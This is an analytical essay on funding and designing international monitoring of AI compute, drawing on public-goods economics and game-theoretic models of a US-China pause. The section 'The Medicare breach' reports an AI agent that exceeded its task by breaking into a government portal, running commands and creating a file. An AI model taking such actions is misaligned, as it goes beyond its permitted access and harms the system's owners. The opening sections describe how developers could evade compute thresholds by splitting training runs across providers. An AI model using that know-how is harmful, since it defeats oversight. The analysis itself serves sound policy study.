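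Even an honest provider may miss a forbidden run if it sees only part of a customer's work. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer needs 1.2 × 10^26. It splits the training equally among three providers, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider records 4 × 10^25 operations, 40% of the threshold, and has nothing to report. Adding up the three records would reveal a run 20% over the threshold.

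Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers watch how fast a customer computes as well as the total. In this example, each provider could see that the customer was on pace to reach the threshold in 75 days, and could ask why it left after 30. The customer could respond by using more providers at once and less computing from each. RAND, a US research organisation, has modelled this kind of evasion using game theory, in which the monitor and the evader each choose their best response to the other. Ansari reports that a developer could in theory have divided the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, into 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Such a split is difficult to detect unless providers share information.

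At the frontier, splitting is harder than the BLOOM example suggests. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much compute as the last. Heim and colleagues argue that if regulators set the threshold just above existing models, a developer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten providers to keep each part below it, and few companies can supply that much compute. The parts must also work together. Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari, but it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, relocation will also become easier, because a developer could use spare chips in several lax countries instead of one huge site.

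Providers could detect many of the training runs that developers split between them by pooling their records, but this creates another chance to free-ride. A provider that shares its records helps everyone detect split runs but risks exposing its customers' business to competitors. If one large provider stays out, developers can hide part of a run there. Competition law may also limit what rivals can tell each other, so Heim and colleagues want a technical system that would compare records without revealing the rest of a customer's data.

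Compute providers' checks on their customers help little when the developer and the provider are the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as OpenAI had with Microsoft and Anthropic had with Amazon when Heim and colleagues wrote. Both sides then profit from rapid progress, which Heim and colleagues say gives them unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Some of the largest training runs take place under these arrangements, so the checks are weakest where a monitoring regime would need them most.

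### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that this happened during internal training and evaluation. The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file.

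The harm from the breach was limited. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But the agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI benefited from training and testing the model this way, while the Australian government had to investigate the breach and repair the portal.

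OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, the company told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the agent first reached the portal. The warning went to a public inbox that officials checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, Information Age found, so the Australian government added to the delay.

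The breach is relevant because a developer's weak oversight in one country caused harm in another, and because the victim depended on the developer's own records to find out. But the breach concerned an agent's conduct, so even a perfect register of OpenAI's chips and an exact count of its operations would not have revealed it. There is also no evidence that OpenAI was relying on others to do its monitoring.

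OpenAI did face some consequences itself. It apologised publicly, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman. The government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. But these consequences followed because OpenAI searched its logs and reported what it found. Australia's own systems had missed the intrusion, so a developer that never looked might have faced none. Unless liability or some other penalty makes concealment worse for a developer than disclosure, a careless developer can fare better than one that checks.

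## When states would pay too little for shared monitoring

Governments would pay for some monitoring out of self-interest alone. The amount depends on how much the most concerned state has at stake, and on whether one state's effort can make up for another's neglect. Blomquist and colleagues expect AI safety to suffer from the usual free-rider problem, but they think powerful states might sometimes pay anyway. A simple model gives an idea of how large the shortfall could be.

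### How much states would supply on their own

Let M be the total monitoring that states supply, in units that cost c each. State i gains b_i ln M from it, where b_i measures how much that state has at stake and ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of M is then worth the same to the state, so going from 100 to 200 units is worth as much as going from 10 to 20. This is reasonable because inspectors would visit the largest and most suspicious sites first.

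One more unit of monitoring is worth about b_i/M to state i, which will pay for it only if that value exceeds c. The state therefore stops paying once M reaches b_i/c. The state with the most at stake, whose b is b_max, stops last. By then an extra unit is worth less than c to every other state, so the others supply nothing and M ends up at b_max/c.

If states decided together, they would count every state's gain from each unit of monitoring, so they would add units until M reached the sum of all the b's divided by c. The ratio of voluntary monitoring to this best level therefore equals the largest state's share of the total benefit.

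Suppose a unit costs $1 million and the b's add up to $1 billion, so the best level is 1,000 units. Ten equal states, each with a b of $100 million, would supply only 100 units in total, or 10% of the best level. Two equal states would supply 500 units, or 50%. If one state had 45% of the total benefit and many small states shared the rest, it would supply 450 units by itself, or 45%. The number of states matters less than the largest state's share of the benefit, so a hundred states, one of which had 45%, would supply more than three equal states.

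The harm from the shortfall varies even more than these percentages do, because the first units are worth the most. Going from 100 units to 1,000 would cost the ten equal states $900 million and bring them $2.3 billion in benefits, so they lose $1.4 billion by acting separately. The two equal states lose only about $190 million by stopping at 500. A regime dominated by one or two large states could therefore fall well short of the efficient level of funding and still provide most of the benefit of an efficiently funded one.

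In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian found the same pattern among people who maintain a shared computer system. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if somebody else could do it at lower cost. Similarly, the government that felt most threatened might end up running the inspections even if another had better inspectors.

Small contributions don't help much in this model. If another state paid for 50 units, the largest state would cut its own supply from 450 to 400, and the total would not change. The economist Scott Barrett discusses this kind of substitution in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). When each extra unit is worth less than the one before, an increase by one country leads others to supply less.

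The largest state might also try to avoid paying. Suppose it receives 45% of the benefit and the next largest receives 20%. If the largest could credibly announce first that it would pay nothing, the next largest would supply 200 units. The largest would lose about $365 million in benefits but save $450 million, and world monitoring would fall from 45% of the best level to 20%. Varian shows more generally that total supply is never higher, and may be lower, when one party can commit before the other. A legislature can make such a refusal credible, as the US Congress did when it capped the American share of UN peacekeeping costs in 1995.

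The model is too pessimistic in assuming that each unit costs the same. Most governments could do a few checks very cheaply, for example by asking their cloud companies for existing records. Suppose that a state's first unit costs 1, its second 2, and so on. Every state then supplies something, b_i/M units, and the total M is the square root of the sum of the b's. If n states decided together, they would supply √n times as much. Ten states acting separately would therefore reach 32% of the best level rather than 10%, and two would reach 71%, however they shared the benefits.

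### When contributions don't simply add up

So far, a unit of monitoring has counted the same whichever state supplied it. Economists call a good like this a *summation good*, because its level depends on the total of all contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares summation goods with weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution sets the level, and best-shot goods, where the largest one does. It finds that under-provision is considerably milder for weakest-link goods than for summation goods, and worse for best-shot goods.

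Experiments later supported him. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants contribute in turn under each of the three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory's prediction that people would free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. They also noted that people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, though this may not be true of finance ministries.

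A state can't free-ride on a weakest-link good in the usual way, because if it stops contributing, the shared level falls to zero for everyone, including itself. Varian shows that identical parties can reach the best level voluntarily, however many there are. But they may also get stuck below it. If every government expects some other government to inspect nothing, it makes sense for each to inspect nothing too, because its own inspections would be wasted. A government that visibly began inspecting would help, because the others could then match it.

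A harder problem arises when states value protection differently. Suppose five states must each supply one unit of monitoring, at a cost of 1, before any of them is protected. They value that protection at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0.5. Together they would spend 5 and gain 10.5. But the last state would pay 1 to gain 0.5, so it supplies nothing, and none of the five is protected.

A subsidy of 0.5 per unit would let the last state break even, and slightly more would give it a reason to take part. Any one of the other four could afford this alone, since even a state that values protection at 2 would have 0.5 left after paying for its own unit and the whole subsidy. But each of the four would rather another paid, so free-riding can reappear among the donors.

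The campaign to eradicate smallpox also struggled to raise money. Eradication required every country to eliminate the disease within its borders. According to Barrett, about $100 million of international aid, spread over roughly ten years, helped to save the world about $1.35 billion a year. Yet voluntary contributions only trickled in, even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett suspects that governments' failure to see how much they would gain mattered more than any wish to let others pay. If he is right, showing each government how much it would gain could have raised more money than appealing to the common good.

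Weakest-link goods also become more fragile as membership grows. If each state has a 90% chance of doing its part, all five members of a small regime will do so 59% of the time. With 50 members the chance is about 0.5%.

The supply of a best-shot good depends mainly on whether any single state gains enough to pay for it. An American charity funded the research behind both polio vaccines, and the whole world has used them since. Barrett argues that states will probably supply an all-or-nothing good if the state that benefits most gains more than the good costs. Suppose a tamper-proof monitoring device costs $100 million to develop and the United States would gain $300 million from it. The United States then has reason to develop the device even if no one else pays, so free-riding by others does not reduce the supply.

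If the device cost $500 million, however, no state would develop it alone, even though together they might gain several billion. They would have to pool their money, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Even at $100 million, states might delay if several could pay, because a second device would add nothing and each might wait for another to go first. This helps explain why Barrett can see this kind of good as easy to provide while Hirshleifer sees it as difficult.

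### Which kind each monitoring task is

Blomquist and colleagues treat monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, and they classify technical breakthroughs as best-shot. This is a fair start, but monitoring consists of several tasks, most of which fall between the pure types. Cornes (2007) calls these intermediate cases *weaker-link* goods when small contributions matter most but the others still count, and *better-shot* goods when large contributions matter most.

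| Task | Kind of good | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracing chips | Weaker-link | Chips missing from one register can go anywhere, but the other registers remain useful |
| Finding undeclared sites | Better-shot | One finder is enough for each site, though more searchers find more sites |
| Checking declared clusters | Weakest-link if developers can move freely, otherwise summation | Mobile developers choose the laxest authority |
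| Inspecting sites | Summation for money, weakest-link for access | Anyone can pay an inspector, but only the host can let one in |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Better-shot | One safe country can receive reports from many others |
| Developing the tools | Best-shot, if rivals accept the design | Every state can use a published design |

How to classify chip tracing depends partly on what the regime is for. Suppose one careless authority loses track of 200,000 advanced chips out of 20 million. Governments that only want to know roughly how much compute each country has could still account for 99% of the chips. But 100,000 H100s can pass the 10^26 threshold in about a month, so the missing chips are more than enough for a forbidden training run. If the aim is to prevent any such run, chip tracing comes close to a pure weakest-link good. Careful American exporters can't by themselves stop chips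 from leaking through another country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that chips worth more than $3 billion may have leaked through Malaysia.

Searches for hidden sites overlap, so the more capable the first searcher is, the less a second one adds. If two intelligence services each have a 60% chance of finding a site and work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. The second service therefore adds 24 percentage points rather than 60. This assumes that whichever service finds the site tells everyone else.

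Checking declared clusters is a weakest-link good only when developers can relocate freely, as in the earlier example of ten jurisdictions. Renting chips abroad makes relocating easier, so the weakest-link problem is likely to be more serious among cloud customers than among companies that own large sites.

Inspection consists of two goods, funding and access. A common agency can hire the same inspector with money from Norway or Japan, so contributions to its budget add up and the simple model applies fairly well. But no amount of Norwegian money will get inspectors into an American data centre, and a state that refuses access does not make up for it by paying generously.

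Whistleblower protection and tool development need fewer suppliers. One well-run reporting channel abroad could serve engineers from dozens of countries, although better protection at home would still encourage more of them to speak up. A single laboratory could design a device for every country to use, if rivals trusted it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries outside the great-power rivalry could act as entrepreneurs for safety. A neutral country might be well placed to develop a device that both the United States and China would examine with an open mind, but the countries with the most advanced AI are currently the main rivals.

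Ordinary free-riding is most likely to affect the common agency's budget. For chip registers, access and domestic checks, the greater danger is that a particular state will not do its part because it gains too little or is too poor.

### The case that a few states would pay anyway

The most hopeful answer to this problem starts from the fact that few countries have much AI compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's data. Epoch AI also found that Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters by May 2025.

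Ownership is just as lopsided. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI has separately estimated that these could make up about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the Chinese total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips abroad that Chinese users access remotely, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten or so. It would be about a sixth of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

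A regime that covered only the United States and China could thus reach about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Members of a small group can also hold one another to an agreement more easily. Barrett notes that if one of two partners stops contributing, the other can credibly threaten to stop too. In a large group, members who cut their own contributions to punish one defector may lose more than they gain.

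What matters in the model is each state's share of the benefit from monitoring, which is not the same as its share of the world's compute. If the two were equal, the United States alone would bring monitoring to 72% of the best level. If benefits followed economic output, the US share would be roughly a quarter. If they followed population, India would have the largest share, about 18%, and the model would predict that India pays for all the monitoring, which nobody expects. The real shares depend on what each government fears and how much it cares, and no one has measured them.

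In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from a good to supply it alone. The world may well be such a group, because the United States might gain enough from monitoring to fund all of it. In the earlier illustration, the staff needed to inspect 500 data centres cost $1.25 billion a year. If an AI catastrophe would cost the United States $10 trillion, it would gain by covering that entire staff cost as long as inspections reduced the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. Anyone who takes the danger at all seriously should consider that a low threshold. The US government currently spends about $10 million a year on its AI standards centre, which suggests that it doesn't yet see the matter this way or doubts that inspections would work.

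Blomquist and colleagues also consider the possibility that a great power might improve everybody's safety while pursuing its own interests, for example by enforcing standards that also protect its technological lead. They add that uncoordinated moves by great powers could intensify the race between them and undo some of the safety gains.

Even when one state is willing to pay for a shared good alone, too little of it may be supplied. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if only the United States made the cuts in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, its own benefits would be 65 times its costs. By Olson's test the group looked privileged. Yet the agency also projected, in figures Barrett reproduces, that ozone loss in 2100 would be 49% if the United States acted alone, compared with 50% if nobody acted and 1.2% under the treaty. The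 benefits to Americans of acting alone would have come mainly from delaying the damage. Monitoring only American data centres might have a similar result, if a dangerous project elsewhere still finished a few years later.

#### Intelligence as a reason to pay

States also have a self-interested reason to monitor compute, because they can keep some of the benefits to themselves. ChinaTalk argues that Washington needs a credible figure for China's compute to know whether US export controls work and how far ahead the US is. It also argues that Washington should require cloud providers to reveal more about their customers.

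In the model, private value of this kind lowers a state's net cost of monitoring. Suppose the largest state receives 45% of the safety benefit, and the intelligence from each $1 million unit is worth $600,000 to it. Its net cost is then $400,000 per unit, and it will supply 1,125 units instead of 450. That exceeds the 1,000 units that all states together would want for safety alone, so intelligence value could, in theory, eliminate the shortfall.

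A state that monitors to gather intelligence would choose what to watch, so the intelligence motive is a strong reason to expect states to look for hidden foreign sites but a weak reason to expect them to open their own. American agencies have good reason to search Inner Mongolia for data centres, but little reason to help foreigners inspect those in Texas. Most AI compute is in the United States, so other countries most need monitoring of sites about which the US government would learn least. China would pay to learn what American companies are training, but it can't buy access that the United States refuses.

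#### Chips as a benefit that members can withhold

Members can't withhold safety from a state that doesn't pay, but they could withhold chips, as Belfield proposes for states that break the safety rules. Access to the chip trade works much like a *club good*, a benefit that many can enjoy at once but that suppliers can deny to non-payers, although the chips themselves are private goods. TSMC's dominance of chipmaking puts the suppliers in a strong position, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

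In the simple model, a state that receives 1% of the safety benefit pays nothing. But if members would cut off its chips unless it paid $10 million a year, it would pay as long as access to the chips was worth more than that, as it surely would be for a country building large data centres. The threat of losing access removes the incentive to free-ride, even if no state cares more about safety than before.

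The Montreal Protocol used a similar arrangement. It restricted trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them. It came into force only once countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had joined. Later amendments provided for payments to developing countries to cover the extra cost of complying. Barrett argues that once enough countries belonged, staying out cost more in lost trade than it saved.

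He contrasts this with the commission that manages Atlantic tuna. It also imposed trade restrictions on countries that broke its rules or did not join, but it had only about 35 members. A country with a large home market or other customers could ignore the restrictions, so they had limited effect.

A chip club would probably resemble the ozone treaty for most importers and the tuna commission for China, which is trying to build its own chips. It would also struggle to exclude the United States. Taiwanese and Dutch companies make things that Nvidia can't do without, but their governments depend too much on American protection to cut off supplies over unpaid dues. The club would therefore have the most difficulty excluding the two states with the most compute. It would be more useful against the lax jurisdictions that create weakest-link problems, because many of them want imported chips and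 have no substitute.

Blomquist and colleagues recognise that the tools for producing safety can be excludable even when safety itself is not. They note that states may keep such tools private to preserve an advantage, even when sharing them would make everyone safer. Companies may invest less in safety research if they expect to have to give the results away.

Their most important objection is that describing AI safety as something all countries owe one another could weaken the demand that leading developers and their governments control the dangers they create. Poorer countries might reasonably resent paying to control those dangers, particularly if the rules also slowed their own development. Climate negotiators responded to similar complaints with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The contribution model can't settle this dispute because it treats all countries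 that refuse to pay alike, whether or not they helped create the danger.

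## When two rival powers would both pay for monitoring

In the contribution models, every extra unit of monitoring makes everyone a little safer. Two rivals that had agreed to stop advancing their AI would have a more specific reason to want monitoring, since each would fear that the other was continuing in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how much monitoring would be needed to remove the temptation to cheat, and whether both countries would be willing to pay for it.

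### The pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts from Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. The group puts the chance of anything like this happening at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo.

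Both countries would move their AI chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips also went to these data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group expects the initial verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Inspectors' pay would presumably be an additional cost.

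Gan's own example is simpler. The pause lasts 36 months and begins at an earlier stage, when AI can automate the engineering of AI software but does not yet match top experts in every field. Both countries stop research that would make their AI more capable but continue safety research. His results therefore don't show how long Plan A itself would last.

### The response window

One country, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. If the follower secretly resumes while the leader stays paused, it catches up partly through its own research and partly by picking up knowledge that already exists at the frontier, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. It provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but near the end the follower relies mostly on its own, slower research. Closing the six-month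 gap therefore takes 12 months. These figures follow the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

The *response window* is the time a country has to act between the start of a rival's secret advance and the point when that advance becomes decisive. Gan treats the advance as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader, so the window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, the leader can restart at once, so its window is 12 months at the beginning of the pause.

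The window shrinks even if nobody cheats, because companies keep building data centres during the pause to serve their customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating 12 months into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day. It catches up in 8.6 months; it would take six if diffusion also sped up with compute. After 24 months of pause, catching up would take only 5.7 months, though a comparison of the two countries' best systems would show no change.

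Kokotajlo has a related worry that if an agreement collapsed after several years, the rivals might resume racing with ten or a hundred times as much compute as they had when they stopped. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the data centres built since the deal would be destroyed if it broke down. That would slow the race after a collapse but could not undo whatever a cheater had achieved before anyone noticed.

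### What each country gains and pays

Gan describes the agreement as a game between two governments. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity, m, which is the average number of findings monitors would make per month if one side cheated. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country i immediately pays η_i × m, where η_i is its cost per unit of monitoring. Both then choose whether to pause or secretly advance. If monitors discover cheating in time, the other country can restart.

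Each country's payoff, before it pays for monitoring, depends on what both do:

| Outcome for country i | Payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | C_i = (1 − p_0)(Y_i + χ_i Z_i) − d_i | 2.5 |
| Breakout: i advances and the rival never responds | T_i = (1 − p_1)(Y_i + Z_i) − c_i | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | R_i = (1 − p_2)(Y_i + χ_i Z_i) − c_i | 1.0 |
| Waiting: i stays paused while the rival advances | S_i = (1 − p_1)Y_i − d_i | 0.6 |

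Y_i is the value of survival to country i, apart from any strategic advantage. Z_i is the extra value of strategic control, and χ_i is the share of control the country would get in a race. The chance of catastrophe is p_0 if neither country advances, p_1 if one does and p_2 if both do. Developing AI costs the country c_i, and pausing costs it d_i. In the example, both countries have Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = 1/2, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, with p_0 = 10%, p_1 = 20% and p_2 = 40%.

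Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would each get 2.5 if both held back.

Monitoring makes a breakout riskier. If country i cheats, monitors find out within the response window w_i with probability 1 − e^(−m w_i). The rival then restarts, which is worth 1.0 to it rather than the 0.6 it would get by waiting, and the cheater gets only the race payoff. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

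e^(−m w_i) T_i + (1 − e^(−m w_i)) R_i ≤ C_i.

Rearranging this gives the deterrence condition:

m ≥ ξ_i / w_i, where ξ_i = ln[(T_i − R_i) / (C_i − R_i)].

The number ξ_i measures how tempting a breakout is, and in the example it is 0.383. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

A country will accept the agreement only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as racing after it has paid for monitoring. This is the participation condition:

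m ≤ (C_i − R_i) / η_i.

Gan's Proposition 4 puts the two conditions together for the leader, A, and the follower, B. Cooperation is supportable if and only if

max(ξ_A / w_A, ξ_B / w_B) ≤ min((C_A − R_A) / η_A, (C_B − R_B) / η_B).

The monitoring needed to deter both countries must cost each country no more than that country gains from cooperating. An agreement is "supportable" if there is an equilibrium, a set of choices that neither country would want to change on its own, in which both accept and keep the agreement.

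Even a low detection rate can deter cheating. At the start of the pause, 0.032 findings a month is enough, which gives a 32% chance of catching a cheat within 12 months. This rate is sufficient because a cheater would gain only 0.7 if it succeeded (3.2 instead of 2.5) but would lose 1.5 if caught.

### How long both would keep paying

Gan sets the monitoring cost, η, at 27 for each country. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. As the window shrinks, the required monitoring takes up more of that gain:

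| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Cost as a share of each country's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 67% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 120% |

The cost equals the gain 18.9 months into the pause, when the window falls to 6.89 months. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but the agreement would be too expensive for the two countries, and both would rather race than pay for it. This would not be free-riding, because neither country expects the other to pay in its place.

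The date moves a good deal when Gan changes one input at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and monitors verify it | 25.5 |
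| The follower has as much compute as the leader, without diffusion | Never |
| The leader would get 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

At half the cost, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the planned pause. From month 31.8 on, the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies. At twice the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, but they have only 12 even on the first day.

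Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer. In the main example, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If the agreement requires the follower to match the leader, the simulated risk of catastrophe over the whole pause falls by 32%. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring.

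### How far to trust the dates

Gan says plainly that his inputs are assumptions about a scenario. He does not base the values he gives to survival and strategic control on evidence. The monitoring cost of 27 is in the same invented units, so nobody can check it against the AI Futures Project's estimate in dollars. He also counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect one's facilities.

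The agreement depends on governments fearing a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they would never restart one. The 10%, 20% and 40% risks of catastrophe in the game represent what governments believe. They are lower than the risks in the underlying scenario, where a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. At 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation is then supportable until month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous, with a 28% risk in a race, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

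Governments might also demand more certainty. At the minimum level of deterrence, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut this to 10% at the start of the pause, monitors would need to make 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. A government might accept the 68% if it trusted its estimate of the rival's payoffs, but probably not if it worried that the rival was reckless or mistaken.

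However, being overtaken during the pause may not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. If all that mattered were reaching that level first, cheating would not give the follower a decisive breakout. The example applies where even a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it before its rival recovered.

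Finally, both countries could sign the treaty, pay for monitoring and still race, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium. If each expects the other to advance, each does better by advancing too, since a country that waits for monitors to confirm the cheating risks a payoff of 0.6. The treaty would therefore also have to give each government reason to expect the other to comply.

### When rivals hide what they have built

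In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the September 2026 paper mentioned earlier, Fudenberg and Koh study how delay in observing a rival affects restraint. They model two companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses a speed of development between zero (a pause) and one (a full race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, also between zero and one. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

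The companies can stay safe by *pacing*, which means advancing together at speed g. If they can see each other's progress immediately, pacing is an equilibrium when the disaster rate in a race is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is an equilibrium when the rate is at most (1 − g)α. Between these limits either could happen, and both companies would prefer pacing.

Suppose instead that each company hides new models from its rival for L periods before releasing them. A company can then race unseen for L periods and build a lead of L(1 − g). It keeps this lead afterwards, because the rival can only match its speed. A longer delay makes racing ahead more profitable, so at intermediate levels of danger the companies can sustain pacing only if L is short enough.

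The longest delay at which pacing can be sustained depends on the disaster rate. Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3 in one of their illustrations. With those values, and a disaster rate that is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 periods at a disaster rate of 0.6 per period, and about 0.35 at a rate of 0.8. At a rate of 1 or more, pacing can be sustained at any delay, and below 0.5 it can't be sustained at all. Racing remains an equilibrium at every delay if L is above zero.

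Companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, an independent AI testing organisation. A company might welcome such an evaluation out of self-interest, because a rival that can see it pacing its development has less reason to race. But observation is free in their model, so the model can't show whether companies would pay for it.

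Faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that cannot resume development once they stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. If it travels faster, each company may be tempted to wait until it sees its rival stop. When the companies have moderate confidence in each other's rationality, a modest improvement in detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and a larger improvement can restore it. Under those conditions, a monitoring system that governments only partly funded might do more harm than a weaker one.

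### Who pays, and who benefits without paying

A power that watches its rival protects itself, so it has a much stronger reason to pay than it would in a large group. The monitoring also depends on both powers. In a regime of a hundred equal states, one government might expect the monitoring to continue without its 1%, but in Gan's game a refusal by either country starts the race, so neither can leave the other to pay alone.

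As with intelligence gathering, each power has less reason to open its own sites than to inspect its rival's. It does gain something here by opening them, because the rival would otherwise refuse to pause, but it still seems more likely to neglect monitoring of its own sites than of its rival's.

Gan's results show when both countries would be willing to pay, but his game rules out free-riding between them by assumption. Each country pays its whole bill before the pause begins, so neither can sign, benefit from the other's restraint, and then pay late or let its equipment decay.

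Each country also covers its own costs, with no transfers between them, and this can end an agreement that the two could afford together. Suppose each unit of monitoring cost the leader 13.5 and the follower 40.5, instead of 27 each. The total would be the same, but the follower would pay for only 0.037 findings a month, and cooperation would stop being supportable before month 6. If the leader paid enough of the follower's bill to equalize their costs, cooperation would again last until month 18.9.

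Neither Gan's model nor Fudenberg and Koh's models include other countries, but those countries could gain a great deal. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month pause cuts the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 2.3% if the first country to reach top-expert AI can end the danger from the other. If it cannot, the benefit is much smaller, and even a 24-month pause only lowers the risk from 99% in a race to 79%.

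Early in the pause, free-riding by these outsiders would do little harm to the agreement, because the two powers would pay for enough monitoring anyway. Later, it could shorten the pause by almost 13 months. If outsiders covered half of each power's bill, the effect would be the same as halving the cost of monitoring, and the pause could last until month 31.8 instead of 18.9. Each outsider would still be tempted to let the others pay, as in the models with many states.

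Outsiders could also weaken the monitoring itself. Chinese companies already train models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, so either power could try to advance secretly in a third country's data centres. Plan A would eventually bring outsiders in as observers that follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these produce. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to Plan A, calls this a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI. That seems too relaxed given this risk. Kokotajlo's version would cover more of the countries where this could happen, since it would ultimately include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, but it might still miss a country that only rents out chips.

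## Secrecy as a separate cause of thin monitoring

Some governments would probably refuse to let inspectors in even if a philanthropist paid for every inspector, camera and chip meter. Free-riding on the budget would then be impossible, but governments would still have secrets to protect. Anyone who checks whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn how a leading laboratory trains its permitted models, and which military projects use the same chips.

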